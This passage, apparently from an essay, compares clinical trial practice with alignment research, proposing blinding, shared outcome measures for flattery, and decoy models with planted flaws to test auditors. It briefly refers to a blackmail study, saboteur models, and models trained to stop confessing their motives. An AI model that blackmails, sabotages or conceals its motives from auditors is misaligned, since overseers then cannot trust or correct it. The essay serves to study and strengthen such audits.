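Rosiglitazone did not change while the RECORD trial ran from 2001 to 2008, so doctors could apply the results to their next patient. Developers may apply an alignment method to a new model before anyone has finished testing it on the old one. Even on the same model, the method's effect may not last. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* states that nobody tested whether the improvements would last through the extensive further training on other tasks that developers commonly do.

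Sören Mindermann, who worked on the blackmail study, told Transformer that AI changes so quickly that researchers need fast, rough exploration as well as rigorous experiments. He is right that a seven-year trial would be useless here, but most of the precautions in this field take only days. A team can also reuse its script for shuffling answers and hiding labels on the next model, so the procedure remains useful long after the estimate is out of date.

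### Medicine argues about outcomes too

A doctor might object that medicine often lacks settled outcomes too. Most trials don't use death as their main outcome. No blood test shows how depressed someone is, so antidepressant trials rely on interviews and questionnaires, and psychiatrists disagree about what these should include. The Hamilton scale, which many of these trials use, gives up to six points for insomnia. A drug that makes patients sleepy can therefore improve their scores without improving their mood.

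Doctors try hardest to blind trials of pain and depression, where people's hopes can easily change the score. In the multiple sclerosis trial, the unblinded neurologists saw a false benefit even though they used a standard disability scale. Alignment researchers who grade flattery or deception have at least as much reason to hide the labels.

This reply shows that a disputed outcome makes blinding more useful, but not that the outcome is the right one. Medicine has an advantage here. Pain is what the patient says she feels, so her report is close to the thing being measured, and she usually wants to get better. A model's account of its own motives doesn't deserve the same trust, since Sheshadri and his co-authors needed only a modest amount of training to make their models stop confessing.

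Doctors and patients in some fields have agreed on a core set of outcomes for every trial to report. Alignment researchers could do the same for a narrow problem such as flattery. For example, they could agree to report how often a model endorses a false claim, praises bad work, and drops a correct answer when the user objects. They wouldn't have to settle what alignment is first, and they could more easily spot a method that improved one measure by making another worse.

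### Experiments that doctors can't do

AI researchers can test two treatments on identical copies of a model at the same time, which a doctor can't do with a patient. They can also train a flaw into a model to find out whether an audit detects it, whereas a doctor couldn't give healthy people a dangerous disease to check a diagnostic test.

Researchers can run identical copies of an auditing agent on identical copies of a model and change only the tools. AuditBench is in effect a trial of auditing tools in which the groups start out exactly alike. A fresh copy of the agent has no memory of the last attempt, so researchers can repeat the same audit, which they could not do with Marks's four teams because the teams would remember the answer.

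However, the copies share the same blind spots, so sixteen investigations by one agent are more like one auditor's repeated attempts than the work of sixteen auditors. Forgetting also has limits, because Sheshadri and his co-authors have published their models and the list of behaviours, and later AI systems may learn the answers in training. Future auditing games will need new planted flaws, some of them kept unpublished.

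Developers could also include decoys, models with planted flaws, among the real models they send for audit. If an auditor examines ten models a year and doesn't know which are decoys, she has to take each one seriously. The share of decoys she catches gives some idea of how reliable her verdicts on real models are, though only for flaws like the planted ones.

Finally, researchers can measure how expectations affect an audit. They could give the transcripts from Treutlein's five models to fresh copies of an auditing agent, telling some copies nothing, others that the model is a suspected saboteur, and the rest that it has already passed its safety tests. If the second group accuses the harmless models far more often, or the third clears the saboteurs, the verdicts depend partly on what the auditor expected to find. Human auditors could take part too, if each sees a given model only once.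 Bowman knew that some of the five models might be saboteurs, whereas an auditor before a real release works for a company that hopes to sell the model. Nobody has measured how much that affects the audit.
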